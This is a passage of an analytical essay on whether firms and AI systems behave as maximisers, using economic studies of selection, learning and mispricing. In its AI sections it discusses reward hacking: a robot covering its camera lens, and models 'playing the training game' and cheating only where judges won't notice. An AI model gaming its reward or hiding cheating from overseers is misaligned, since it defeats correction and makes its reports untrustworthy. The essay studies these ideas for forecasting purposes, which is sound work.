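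Sidney Winter took up that task in 1964. He saw that selection can't work unless behaviour persists. A firm that chose well by luck will have more money next year, but no better way of choosing. In 1982 Winter and Richard Nelson proposed that firms' behaviour persists through routines, which are settled ways of pricing, hiring and investing that play the role of genes in evolution. In their model, firms reinvest their earnings, prices are fixed and every firm can use the same technology. The firms with the most profitable routine grow fastest and eventually dominate.

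Nelson and Winter recognised that the most profitable routine may change with market conditions. Blume and Easley later found that this can undo the result. When prices depend on which firms have grown, the growth of efficient firms can shift prices in favour of inefficient ones, which can even drive efficient firms out.

Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that maximisers can also lose when firms are large enough to affect the price. Suppose that two firms share a market, each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 100 minus their total output. If both make 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns 900, and neither could earn more by changing only its own output. If one firm raises its output to 36, the price falls to 34 and that firm earns 864, but its rival earns only 720. If the rival then switches to its new most profitable output, 27, it earns 729 while the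 aggressive firm earns 972, so a market that removes the less profitable firm will remove the maximiser.

### A profitable way to go bankrupt

In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) showed that maximising profit can itself cause a firm to fail. In their model, a firm's earnings vary randomly, and its owner decides each period how much to pay out to investors and how much to keep in reserve. The firm fails if its reserves run out. Maximising profit here means maximising the expected total of all payouts, with later ones counting for less. Each extra pound in reserve does less good than the one before, so above a certain level investors gain more from receiving the next pound than from leaving it in the firm. A profit-maximising owner pays out everything above that level, so the reserves never grow beyond it, and a long run of losses will almost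 certainly use them up eventually.

A firm can escape certain failure by giving up a little profit, as an invented example shows. Suppose a firm gains £1 million in 60 per cent of years and loses £1 million in the others, and its investors value a payment 2.5 per cent less for each year they wait. The most profitable policy is to hold £5 million in reserve and pay out anything above that. A firm that starts with £5 million and follows this policy will last 74 years on average, but it is certain to fail eventually. If it instead keeps every fifth million that it would have paid out, its payouts are worth about 9 per cent less to investors, but it has a roughly even chance of never failing, because each million it keeps makes failure less likely.

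Dutta and Radner show that a firm that doesn't maximise profit can still attract investors, because the owner of an unusually good business can offer the market rate of return and have money left over. If new firms keep arriving and some of them behave this way, then after a long time almost none of the survivors will be profit-maximisers. The selection argument holds in their model only if investors can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. The model leaves out takeovers, which could remove owners who hoard too much. They leave open how much takeovers would change their results, since that depends on how much a takeover costs.

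The theorem concerns unlimited time, and few forecasts cover as long as 74 years. A firm that keeps larger reserves may also respond to a tax or a wage rise much as a maximiser would, so the result does little to undermine predictions about the direction of change. But it shows that a process can reliably select for survival without selecting for profit.

For selection to produce maximisers, some systems have to try something close to maximising, and successful behaviour has to persist and spread. The process also has to run for long enough in an environment where the same behaviour stays best. Finally, whatever decides survival has to match the quantity the forecaster thinks the survivors maximise.

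### Learning to bid

A firm that learns from its results can improve without waiting for its rivals to go bankrupt, but Alchian doubted that trial and error would take it to maximum profit. To get there, the firm has to tell whether each change helped, which is hard if conditions shift at the same time. A series of small improvements also has to lead to that maximum. Alchian compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound.

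*Just starting out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2017) studies a British market that was unusually well suited to observing how firms learn. Power stations sell a standby service called frequency response, in which the grid operator, National Grid, adjusts their output at short notice to keep the frequency of the supply steady. Until November 2005 they had to provide it at a fixed price. After that they submitted bids every month and could see what their rivals had bid. At first they didn't know how rivals would behave or how much National Grid would care about price. Demand and the set of firms stayed fairly stable for the first three and a half years, so most changes in bids during that time probably came from learning.

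The average price rose from £3.1 to £7.2 per megawatt-hour by February 2007. Drax, which became the largest seller, hired a trader to handle its bids in 2006, and its revenue from the market more than tripled within a year. Then two rivals, Seabank and Barking, cut their bids sharply and took much of Drax's business. In late 2007 Drax raised its bid for exactly two months, then lowered it again when nobody followed. By May 2009 the average price had fallen to £4.8, and it stayed between £4.3 and £5.1 until the study ended in October 2011. The bids took three and a half to four years to become consistent with a Nash equilibrium, in which no firm could earn more by changing only its own bids.

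While prices were falling, a learning model predicted them better than an equilibrium model, which predicted an almost immediate drop to the level that prices reached about two years later. The learning model assumed that firms expected rivals to bid much as they had recently, and estimated from past data how strongly price affected demand. Once prices settled, the two models predicted about equally well.

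Pakes (2018), in *Firm Learning and Market Equilibrium*, explains that the researchers estimated costs by assuming that firms made no errors on average in the late period. Late bids therefore match profit maximisation partly because of this assumption. Better evidence is that the equilibrium model predicted bids well through changes in fuel costs and market conditions, most of which happened late in the study.

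Firms earned on average only 3.5 per cent less than they could have if they had known demand and their rivals' bids. Pakes suggests that this may be why they adjusted so slowly. The mark-up firm in the earlier pricing example gave up a similar share of its profit when demand rose, and it too would have had little reason to notice. A system can achieve its goal almost as well as a maximiser would while acting very differently from one.

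### Calculating the best action

A system that calculates can choose well in a new situation, without waiting for competition or experience to correct it. But it can only compare the options it knows about. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), tested whether large Indian textile firms were missing profitable options. They gave randomly chosen plants free management consulting and compared them with control plants, which received only a diagnosis of their problems. The consulting covered mostly ordinary practices, such as tracking defects and inventory.

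Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year. The Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues such trials, reports that quality defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth, and annual profit rose by about $325,000. The consultants said the work would have cost around $250,000 at their usual rates, so a firm paying full price would have recovered the money in about nine months. The trial covered only 17 firms, but random assignment makes it hard to argue that the practices were unsuited to them.

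Bloom and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of information. An owner who has never heard of a practice, or doesn't believe that it would pay, can try hard to maximise profit and still not adopt it. Competition had not corrected the mistake, because limits on managers' time seemed to stop better-run firms from expanding and driving out the others. Imitation, which Alchian had treated as the economic counterpart of heredity, did not correct it either. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reported that nine years after the experiment, many practices had spread between plants of the same firm but few had spread to other firms in the study. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they adopted, often because a manager had left or directors lacked time. They still used more of the practices than the control plants did,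 by 19.7 percentage points according to a World Bank post by one of the researchers.

A language model trained on much of the internet has probably read about stock control, so it is unlikely to be ignorant in the way these owners were. But it still can't compare every plan. If an agent has ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, it has 10²⁰ possible sequences, and checking a billion a second would take about 3,000 years. It has to rely on shortcuts that rule out most plans without examining them, and those shortcuts can be wrong in the same way as the owners' beliefs. The system also needs a goal to judge plans by, and its instructions or training may not supply the one the forecaster has in mind.

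### From markets to training

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has compared corporations and AIs in detail. He imagines a corporation with a humanitarian mission, and an AI whose developer trains it to follow a written specification. The market acts on the corporation from outside, much as a developer acts on an AI by trying different models and training set-ups and keeping some of them. The corporation also changes more slowly from within, as its staff respond to incentives over several years, and Kokotajlo compares this to training on reward.

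He thinks a two-step description often fits such a corporation: it rules out options that clearly conflict with its mission statement and codes of conduct, then picks whichever remaining option brings the most profit, power or prestige. He leaves open what description will fit a very capable AI. If the two-step description fits, a forecaster should expect the AI to maximise among permitted options and where the rules are vague, but not to break a clear rule. In the quota experiment, for example, the agent would ask its supervisor for more computing time rather than use another team's password.

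Several of the conditions for selection hold better in AI training than in markets. Each adjustment starts from the parameters that the last one left, and models can be copied exactly, so training keeps its results, whereas a firm can lose what it has learned when a manager leaves. A training run can also make an enormous number of adjustments in the time a power station takes to learn the result of one month's bids. Finally, a firm that makes some profit may go decades without pressure to improve, but a training algorithm will usually go on strengthening whichever of two successful behaviours scores higher.

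Training can only strengthen behaviour that the system tries, or other behaviour that happens to depend on the same parameters. It can also get stuck at a point where every small adjustment makes the score worse. Even if the scoring rule stays fixed throughout training, users will put the finished system into situations that training did not cover.

Developers then choose which systems to keep, weighing the training score alongside sales, running costs, safety tests and whether a model will embarrass them. A model that pursued its score in ways that alarmed customers might not last, much as Dutta and Radner's most profitable firms don't last. If a developer trains a hundred variants and keeps the one that does best on a noisy test, some of that variant's apparent ability will be luck, as with Borel's coin-tossers.

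### What reward produces

Suppose that training does reliably raise a system's score. A forecaster might infer that the system will want a high score and will, if it can, take control of whatever awards it. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that this doesn't follow. In one of the simplest methods of training on reward, the algorithm changes the parameters *θ* after each action by

Δ*θ* = *α* · *R* · ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*)

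Here *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the system takes action *a* in situation *s*, and ∇ log *π* is the direction that moves the parameters to make that action more likely. *R* is the reward, and *α* is a small number that sets the step size. Reward therefore determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces what the system just did. The formula does not require the system to represent reward, let alone want it.

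A cleaning robot that earns a point whenever a camera shows a clean floor might come to aim at picking up litter, having a clean floor or making the camera register one. As long as it earns its points by sweeping, all three aims produce the same actions and the same reward, so its aim can't be inferred from its score. If the robot covers the lens with a picture of a clean floor and earns a point, training will make it more likely to do so again. If it never tries this, training never reinforces it. People's goals can also differ from reward. Someone can know that a drug would strongly stimulate the brain's reward system and refuse it because of things they already care about.

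Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher, made the opposing case that summer. She considered a capable model that developers train on many tasks using human judgements of its work. The judges will sometimes make mistakes, and then a model that works out what will earn a high rating will score better than one that is honest or tries to do what the judges really want. Since training favours whatever scores higher, she expected it to push models towards what she called "playing the training game". Such a model might pursue reward for its own sake or as a means to another goal.

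The arguments are compatible, since Turner is right about what the algorithm requires and Cotra describes conditions that could lead it to produce a reward-seeker anyway. The likely outcome depends on how often training scores fail to reflect how well the system did the intended task, whether the system tries to exploit those failures, and whether anyone catches it. A forecaster can look for evidence on each. Punishing the cheating that judges detect will help if it teaches the system not to cheat, but it could also teach the system to cheat only where judges won't notice.

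### Paying to end up where you started

Some theorists expect capable agents to become maximisers however they are trained, because inconsistent agents do worse than consistent ones. Suppose an agent buying supplies prefers supplier A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to switch to a supplier it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to switch to C, then to B, then back to A. It has spent $3 to end up where it began, and a trader could repeat this cycle, which philosophers call a money pump, until the agent ran out of money.

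The agent in this example violates transitivity, the usual name for the consistent ranking that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. The theorem has three other conditions. Completeness requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Independence requires that its preference between two options stays the same if both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead. Continuity requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough. An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it maximises expected utility. If any agent that violates one of these conditions is vulnerable to money pumps, and capable agents avoid money pumps, then capable agents will act as expected-utility maximisers.

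The philosopher Adam Bales thinks this argument fails at each step. Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest thing to one involves an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of C, whether 10 per cent or one in a billion. This may seem unwise, but the agent avoids a risk of C each time it pays, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss.

Bales also doubts that developers or competition would remove every inconsistency. An inconsistency does harm only if someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and can offer the right trades. That person could often use lies or threats instead, and consistent preferences don't protect against those. Removing inconsistencies also takes effort and computing power that could make the system better at something else. Company boards still decide by majority vote despite strong competition, even though this can give them circular preferences.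 If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

Finally, Bales points out that even an agent that maximised expected utility would be unpredictable without some limit on what its utility function could be, for the same reason as Shah's twitching robot. He allows that the threat of exploitation may still push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they meet often and where someone is likely to take advantage of them. That supports predicting a tendency, but not the claim that any sufficiently capable agent will be a maximiser.

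Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, challenges a step that Bales accepts, the money pump argument for completeness. Suppose that an agent has no preference between a job in London and one in Paris, and that raising or lowering either salary by £100 would not change this. The agent's preferences have a gap, since an indifferent agent would take whichever job paid slightly more. It could swap the London job for the Paris job, then swap that for the London job at £100 less, and be certain to end up worse off. Thornley argues that the agent can keep this gap without being exploitable if it never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the London job, it would refuse the same job at lower pay.

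Defenders of the money pump usually assume that a rational agent's choice depends only on what it can still get, not on what it gave up earlier. Thornley's rule violates that assumption, but it is hard to see why a capable agent should ignore its past if remembering would save it money. The rule does require a reliable memory. An AI agent that began each session with no record of earlier offers could lose £100 by accepting the Paris job in one session and a version of the London job worth £100 less in the next.

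John Wentworth and David Lorell offered a different reply in 2023. They compared an agent with gaps in its preferences to a committee whose members can each veto a change. Suppose one proposal would raise the first member's utility by 10 and lower the second's by 1, and another would do the reverse. The member who would lose vetoes each proposal, so neither member gains anything. If they agree in advance to accept both, each gains 9. Such agreements set how much of one member's interest the agent will trade for another's, which fills the gaps in its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect agents with gaps to have a reason to close them.

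This reply is stronger than the original money pump because it does not need a hostile trader. But the agent has to foresee that both kinds of proposal will come up and be able to bind itself to the bargain. Sami Petersen also responded in 2023 with a formal rule, similar to Thornley's, that lets an agent keep incomplete preferences without ending up with something strictly worse than it could have had. He argued that following the rule need not close the gaps in its preferences over time. The dispute is now about whether training and self-improvement will in fact close them, which a theorem about rational choice can't settle.

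### The kind of goal-directedness that sells

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, asks in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) whether the goal-directedness that these pressures favour would be the dangerous kind. She accepts that many utility-maximisers would have a reason to control anything that could help them. But a system can push towards an outcome in many situations without taking every opportunity to bring it about. She calls such systems pseudo-agents. A thermostat is a very simple one. A more capable version might also open and close the windows, while something close to a maximiser might buy up research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. She also imagines a household robot, made of a vast number of reflexes, that reliably tidies the house but has no tendency to look for strange new ways to do so.

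Buyers want some goal-directedness, because a system that can work out how to meet an objective saves them from having to do so themselves. Grace doubts that they want as much as possible. If a strong maximiser causes serious harm whenever its goal is slightly wrong, weaker ones will often cause lesser harm, and customers will notice. She observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to favour a level of agency that does much of what users want without too many harmful side effects. That level may still be higher than is good for society, since some of the harm will fall on people who aren't customers.

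In 2022 she raised the possibility that demand would be mostly for systems that turn an input into an output, like an image generator, without trying to bring anything about. Developers have since sold many agents that carry out long tasks, so her argument now depends on what kind of agents these are. It is weakest where a system faces opponents who adapt, as in trading or war, because customers there may pay for the unforeseen strategies that an ordinary employer would dislike. Even if most buyers prefer milder agents, a few developers could still build stronger ones.

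Grace also questions how far systems will move towards consistency on their own. An agent might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, its preferences are still circular. Grace thinks most such corrections probably help, but she points out that nobody has shown how quickly they would turn an actual system into a maximiser. We also don't know how close to a maximiser a system must be before it is dangerous. Without estimates of these two quantities, we can't predict from the pressure towards consistency whether a disaster will happen within ten years, or at all.

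Grace then applies the whole argument for catastrophe to corporations instead of AIs. Corporations are goal-directed, economic pressure keeps them that way, and their goals differ from those of people in general. They also have more resources and abilities than any individual. Yet most people think society can keep the harm they do within limits. A defender of the argument might answer that corporations are less coherent or less intelligent than a superhuman AI would be, or that the people who work in them can refuse to go along. Grace replies that defenders then have to add these differences to the argument about AI as premises and show that they hold. The point about staff, for example, depends on how much of a corporation's work people still do.

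## Checking the record of profit maximisation on firms

Grace's comparison relies on corporations being goal-directed. Economists could in principle measure how closely a firm pursues profit, but they seldom do, because firms keep their costs secret. Most work on prices or bids, including the study of Britain's frequency-response market, infers a firm's costs by assuming that it maximised profit, so it cannot test that assumption. To test it, researchers need to learn about costs and demand in some other way, which few markets make possible.

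### Bidding for electricity in Texas

Texas is an exception because its power stations use similar technology and public records show how efficiently each one turns fuel into electricity, so researchers can estimate what an extra unit of output costs. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, used such estimates to judge firms' bids in the market that the grid operator runs to keep supply equal to demand. Firms traded only 2 to 5 per cent of Texan electricity in that market and sold the rest under private contracts.

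Each firm told the operator a day ahead how much electricity it would generate. It then submitted a schedule of how much more it would produce if the price was high and how much it would cut back if the price was low. A firm that cuts back buys electricity from the market to meet its contracts, so it gains whenever the market price is below its cost of generating. The theory predicts that a firm with electricity to sell will ask for a price above its cost, and that the markup will depend on how much its sales lower the market price.

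Hortaçsu and Puller calculated the most profitable bid schedule for each of 35 firms, for an early-evening hour on weekdays between September 2001 and January 2003. They scored the actual bids on a scale where 0 per cent is what the firm would have made by not bidding and 100 per cent is the most it could have made. Because no firm knew its rivals' bids in advance, they checked whether 100 per cent was a fair standard by calculating what each firm would have earned if it had assumed that its rivals would bid as they had three days earlier. Firms could have followed this simple rule at the time, and it would have earned them $1,193 an hour on average, out of a possible $1,204.

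| Firm | Attainable profit per hour | Achieved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $4,333 | $3,422 | 79% |
| TXU | $3,159 | $1,243 | 39% |
| Central Power and Light | $2,407 | $185 | 8% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | $2,380 | $140 | 6% |
| Calpine | $2,214 | $820 | 37% |
| City of Bryan | $488 | $221 | 45% |
| Brownsville | $343 | $173 | 50% |

Twenty-two of the 35 firms scored below 20 per cent, and two of those would have done better staying out of the market. Most of the weak firms offered prices that kept them from trading. Guadalupe, for example, had a generating unit that could raise or lower its output at a cost of $28 per megawatt-hour. On one evening in May 2002, it asked for at least $33 to produce more and offered to produce less only if the price fell to $11.

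Hortaçsu and Puller think many firms had too little at stake to bid well. One market participant told them that even a simple trading desk would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. Among firms that did their own bidding, a firm's score was about 9 percentage points higher for every extra 100 megawatts it could profitably have sold. Neither the type of power station nor public ownership explained the pattern.

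The table shows that stakes can't be the whole explanation. Bryan and Brownsville, two small municipal utilities, did better than most firms even though they had little to gain. Guadalupe gave up $2,240 in the hour studied. Over 260 weekdays, that one hour a day would have come to about $580,000, more than half the cost of running a trading desk. *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019), a later study of the same market, uses a model in which some firms think further ahead than others about how their rivals will bid. It finds that a firm's sophistication depended on its managers' education as well as its size.

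The weak bidders also raised the cost of producing electricity, because cheap power stations stood idle while more expensive ones ran. Production in this market cost 27 per cent more than it would have if every firm had bid its costs. Hortaçsu and Puller attribute 81 per cent of the excess to firms whose bids kept them out of the market, although this calculation covers only 62 of the 220 evenings. An economist who assumed that every firm maximised profit would have blamed the whole excess on large firms' use of market power, which accounted for only 19 per cent.

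### Bagels, supermarkets and prices ending in 99

The same firm can be good at one decision and poor at another. In *Bagels and donuts for sale*, Levitt (2016) studied an MIT-trained economist who ran a bagel and doughnut delivery business. Levitt had records of more than 80,000 deliveries over twelve years, and could easily see what an extra bagel cost. Under marginalism, the last bagel in a delivery should bring in, on average, just what it costs. If a bagel costs 25 cents and sells for a dollar, the last one should sell on a quarter of days.

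The economist was extremely good at choosing quantities, but he would have earned more by charging higher prices. This is probably because he got better feedback on quantities. He could see the same day whether he had delivered too many bagels or too few, but he rarely changed his prices, so he had few chances to learn how customers would respond to higher ones, and his training in economics did not make up for that.

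Retail chains have far more data on prices, and more staff to analyse it. *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow, 2019) studied 73 chains of supermarkets, drugstores and general discount stores, with more than 22,000 shops in total. It used sales records to estimate how sensitive each shop's customers were to price. Robinson's rule for margins implies that a shop should charge 1.5 times its cost in a neighbourhood where a 1 per cent rise in price cuts sales by 3 per cent. If the same rise cuts sales by only 2.5 per cent, the shop should charge 1.67 times its cost, or 11 per cent more.

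Customers' price sensitivity varied widely between shops in the same chain, yet most chains charged nearly the same price for a product everywhere. Prices within a chain varied only a small fraction as much as the rule implies. The rule predicted differences between chains much better, since chains with less sensitive customers charged more on average, by roughly the predicted amount. An economist could therefore use profit maximisation to predict which of two chains charges more. But to predict what one shop will charge after its neighbourhood becomes richer, it would be better to assume that the shop will keep charging the same as the rest of its chain.

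DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain gave up $16 million a year by not adjusting its prices to each shop's customers. People in the industry often explained uniform pricing by managers' inertia or by concern for the brand, since customers might resent paying more than people across town. If the cause is inertia, the chains are making a mistake, but if resentful customers would shop elsewhere, some of the $16 million is not a real loss and the chains are closer to maximising profit than they appear.

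*More Than a Penny's Worth* (Avner Strulov-Shlain, 2023) examined another decision that retailers make constantly, whether to end a price in 99 cents. Shoppers pay too much attention to the leftmost digit, so $4.99 seems much cheaper than $5.00. Using sales of about 3,500 products at 25 American chains, Strulov-Shlain estimated that shoppers reacted to a one-cent rise from a price ending in 99 as if it were more than 20 cents. A retailer that maximised profit would therefore use many prices ending in 99 and avoid prices just above a whole dollar.

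All the chains favoured prices ending in 99, but their prices as a whole would have maximised profit only if shoppers were much less biased than they are. Strulov-Shlain concluded that the chains were following rules of thumb, and that this cost them 1 to 4 per cent of their gross profit.

### Why a wrong price can cost so little

George Akerlof and Janet Yellen explained in 1985 why firms can behave quite differently from maximisers and lose little by it. Near its maximum, profit hardly changes when the price changes. In the earlier pricing example, where a unit costs 20 to make, the best price is 60 and the firm earns 1,600. Its profit at any price *P* is

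profit = 1,600 − (*P* − 60)²

A firm that charges 54, which is 10 per cent too little, still earns 1,564, only 2.25 per cent less than the maximum. If it charges 57, the error is half as large and the shortfall in profit is a quarter as large, about 0.6 per cent.

The error affects the firm's customers much more than it affects the firm. At a price of 54, they buy 46 units instead of 40. The difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay rises from 800 to 1,058, so they gain 258 while the firm loses 36. Akerlof and Yellen applied this reasoning to recessions. When the money supply falls, each firm that leaves its prices unchanged loses very little, but if many firms do so, output and employment can fall substantially.

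High profit is therefore weak evidence that a firm is doing what a maximiser would do. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the firm in the example earns at least 95 per cent of the maximum. Its price could be anywhere from about 51 to 69, and its sales anywhere from about 31 to 49 units. Similarly, a high benchmark score is weak evidence of how an AI system will act if very different strategies score almost equally well.

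The same arithmetic helps to explain uniform pricing. Suppose a chain has one shop in each of the two neighbourhoods and charges 1.58 times its cost in both. It loses less than 1 per cent of its profit in each shop, although the most profitable prices for the two shops are 11 per cent apart. But a small percentage of a large chain's profit is still a lot of money. A chain could hire many analysts for $16 million a year, so its managers must either be unaware of the loss or have some other reason to accept it.

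Akerlof and Yellen's argument also assumes that profit changes smoothly with price, but it doesn't at a whole dollar. Suppose an item costs a shop $3.50 and each 1 per cent rise in price cuts sales by 2.5 per cent. If shoppers treat the step from $4.99 to $5.00 as a rise of 20 cents, the shop loses about 10 per cent of its sales, while its margin rises only from $1.49 to $1.50. The argument also doesn't apply to large errors, such as those of the Texan firms that priced themselves out of the market and gave up most of the profit they could have earned.

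### Football coaches who kicked too often

It is hard to test whether firms maximise profit, partly because a firm may also want other things, such as a good reputation. Romer (2006), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, reduced this problem by studying tactics in professional American football, where almost everything a team gains from a tactical decision comes from winning. The selection argument should also work unusually well there. When Romer wrote, head coaches earned about $3 million a year, teams replaced more than a fifth of them annually, and any coach could copy successful rivals.

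A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. If it has not done so after three, it can use the fourth to try again (called "going for it"), kick the ball far down the field to the other team, or try to kick it between the posts for three points. If it tries again and fails, the other team takes over the ball where the play ends.

Romer used records of 732 games from 1998 to 2000 to estimate how many points it was worth to have the ball at each place on the field, including the value of whatever position followed. He could then compare the average value of kicking on fourth down with that of going for it. He used only the first quarter of each game, before the score and the clock affect what a team should do. Teams went for it so rarely on fourth down that he estimated their chances of success from 4,733 third-down plays.

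A team on fourth down, two yards from its opponent's goal line, is almost certain to score three points if it kicks. Going for a touchdown has about a three-in-seven chance of scoring seven, so it also yields three points on average. But if the attempt fails, the opponent gets the ball two yards from its own goal line, a much worse position than it would usually have after the other team scores. Going for the touchdown therefore raises the chance of winning by about 3 percentage points. Teams in Romer's sample kicked all nine times they were in this position.

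Teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where going for it was better on average. They went for it on only 9 of the 1,604 where kicking was better. Romer estimated that correcting these decisions throughout a game would raise a team's chance of winning by about 2.1 percentage points, or slightly more than one extra win every three seasons.

Romer used third downs to estimate how often fourth-down attempts would succeed, although both teams may play differently when failure means losing the ball. He checked the estimates against 1,338 actual fourth-down attempts, and the results were almost exactly what the third downs predicted. The check isn't perfect, because teams chose when to make those attempts. But two yards from the goal line, a team needs only an 18 per cent chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, and its actual chance was about 45 per cent. The estimates would have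 to be very wrong for an attempt there to be a mistake.

Romer considered two explanations. Coaches, owners or fans might dislike failed gambles in themselves, but to explain the kicking, they would have to care roughly three times as much about a fall in the chance of winning as about an equal rise. Or coaches might want only to win but rely on intuition that made them too cautious. Romer could not tell from his data which explanation was right, but he pointed out that teams would go on kicking if the cause was people's preferences, and would kick less as better data and analysis became available if it was poor judgement.

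Teams now kick much less on fourth down. According to the NFL's *Going for it on Fourth Down Becoming the New Norm* (2020), they went for it 26.2 per cent of the time in 2019 when they had five yards or fewer to go, excluding the most critical moments of games. That was the highest rate in at least two decades. Fox Sports reports that when only one yard was needed, teams went for it 42 per cent of the time in 2014 and 71 per cent in 2024. PFF's *Identifying the NFL’s most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* gives an average of 30.75 attempts per team in 2025, a record, compared with 16.72 ten years earlier, when the season was only one game shorter.

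NFL teams have also moved towards what statistical models recommend. Halfway through the 2021 season, teams were going for it on fourth down in 55 per cent of the situations where the league's own model advised it, a six-year high according to the NFL's *Next Gen Stats Decision Guide* (2021). In 2025 the Los Angeles Rams followed that advice 18 times out of 21, which was only the fourth-highest rate in the league, according to the team's *Why Sean McVay has been more aggressive than ever on fourth downs*.

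Romer expected these changes if coaches had been making mistakes. Other causes also contributed. *NFL’s fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025* (Lethbridge Herald, 2025) also mentions a new kickoff rule and changes to the ball that have helped kickers score from further away. Coaches may also have become less afraid of criticism as going for it on fourth down became normal. But if coaches had kicked so often only because they disliked failed gambles, it would be a strange coincidence for that dislike to fade as teams began using models that advised them to gamble.

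Teams took decades to correct the mistake, although Virgil Carter and Robert Machol had concluded in 1978 that they kicked too often near the opponent's goal line. Coaches could hardly have learned this from their own results. If a choice changes the chance of winning by 3 percentage points, a team would need about 4,400 games with each option to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference from wins and losses. Owners who hired and fired coaches on their results faced the same problem, so selection could not correct the mistake quickly either.

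This history is a reason for caution when using an AI system's past behaviour to predict how its successors will behave. A more capable version may stop failing to maximise if the earlier system failed because it couldn't work out the best action, but if the earlier system wanted something else, greater capability may only help its successor get that.

### What separates good predictions from bad ones

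Only the Texas study directly tests whether firms come closer to maximising profit when they have more at stake, and it compared firms that also differed in other ways, rather than changing a firm's stakes to see what happened. The stakes of a single decision matter too, not just those of the whole business, as the football example illustrates. A coach's job depends on winning, but one kick in the first quarter makes little difference to whether he keeps it.

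The Texas study can't separate the effect of higher stakes from the effect of size. A large firm gains more from each improvement in its bids, and it can also spread the cost of a trading desk over more sales. Size doesn't guarantee good decisions, because large retail chains charge the same price to very different customers. It may even contribute to uniform pricing if one manager sets prices for hundreds of shops.

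The evidence on feedback is weaker. The bagel seller made one decision with quick feedback and another without, but he was one man and the decisions differed in other respects. In Texas the market cleared every 15 minutes, yet firms' scores rose by only about 10 percentage points a year. Several bidders told Hortaçsu and Puller that they lacked the resources to review how well their past bids had done. Power stations' bidding in the new British market for frequency response also took about four years to stabilise. As Alchian argued, a firm learns little from its results unless it can tell which changes helped. None of these studies varied feedback in an experiment. The closest is the trial in Indian textile plants, which showed that firms can miss profitable practices because they lack information.

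The results also suggest that profit maximisation predicts the direction of a response better than its size. Retailers favoured prices ending in 99, as a maximiser would, but responded too weakly to their customers' bias. Football teams went for it somewhat more often around the opponent's 35-yard line, where kicking gains least, but still far less often than they should have. Hortaçsu and Puller could not observe firms' contracts, so they inferred them by assuming that each firm at least knew whether it would gain from a higher or lower price. They therefore assumed the direction of the response and tested only its size.

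None of these researchers set out to compare directions with levels, so this pattern only modestly supports Machlup. Predictions of direction are also easier to get right, since a random guess between up and down is right half the time. Even a correct one may be of little use. Prices within a retail chain tended to be higher where customers were less sensitive to price, but the differences were so small that a shopper would hardly notice them.

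Many of the most worrying forecasts about AI predict the level of a behaviour, not just the direction in which it changes. If an agent took slightly more computing time when its quota was short, that would confirm a prediction about direction. The fear that a system will take every computer it can reach is a prediction about an extreme level, and these studies give much less reason to trust predictions of that kind.

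### When judges assume that firms maximise profit

American courts have to predict what firms will do even where nobody has run a test like these. In antitrust cases, which concern cartels, monopolies and mergers, they assume that firms maximise profit. Francis (2025), in *Post-Profit Antitrust*, explains that when two companies want to merge, a court asks what would be most profitable for the merged firm and whether that would harm consumers. A court may also reject a conspiracy claim if the conspiracy would have made no economic sense. In a 2019 case involving AT&T, a federal appeals court treated profit maximisation as a principle of antitrust law rather than a question of fact.

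Courts do make exceptions, but not consistently. In 1996 two non-profit hospitals that wanted to merge persuaded a judge that they would not exploit their market power as ordinary businesses might. In a 2011 case against the tax-preparation company H&R Block, the court accepted evidence that one of its rivals was a "lifestyle company" and not a vigorous competitor.

Francis argues that antitrust law does not need to assume that firms maximise profit, and that firms can harm consumers without doing so. Airlines might agree to switch to a cleaner but more expensive fuel, raising fares and lowering their own profits. A chief executive with a monopoly on one car part might sell it only together with another, at a loss, to punish a rival who had insulted him. A Catholic hospital might buy a competitor and stop it from providing abortions and sterilisations. A court that assumes profit maximisation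 may conclude that such conduct didn't or won't happen, and so fail to prevent the harm.

Under Francis's main proposal, anyone bringing a civil antitrust case could either use the usual assumption that firms maximise profit or offer evidence that the firm had done something unprofitable or was likely to. They would still have to show that the firm's conduct weakened competition in a way that contributed to its power over prices. Francis also offers a more cautious alternative, in which only the Federal Trade Commission would bring such cases, using its existing power to prohibit unfair methods of competition.

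The firms being sued would not get the same choice. Francis imagines Discount Dave, a chief executive who promises to keep prices low after a merger that would make raising them profitable. Dave might be lying or mistaken, and even if he isn't, he might change his mind or lose his job. Companies also write their own records, so they could easily prepare evidence of good intentions. Francis would therefore have courts disregard such promises unless the other side had already abandoned the assumption of profit maximisation.

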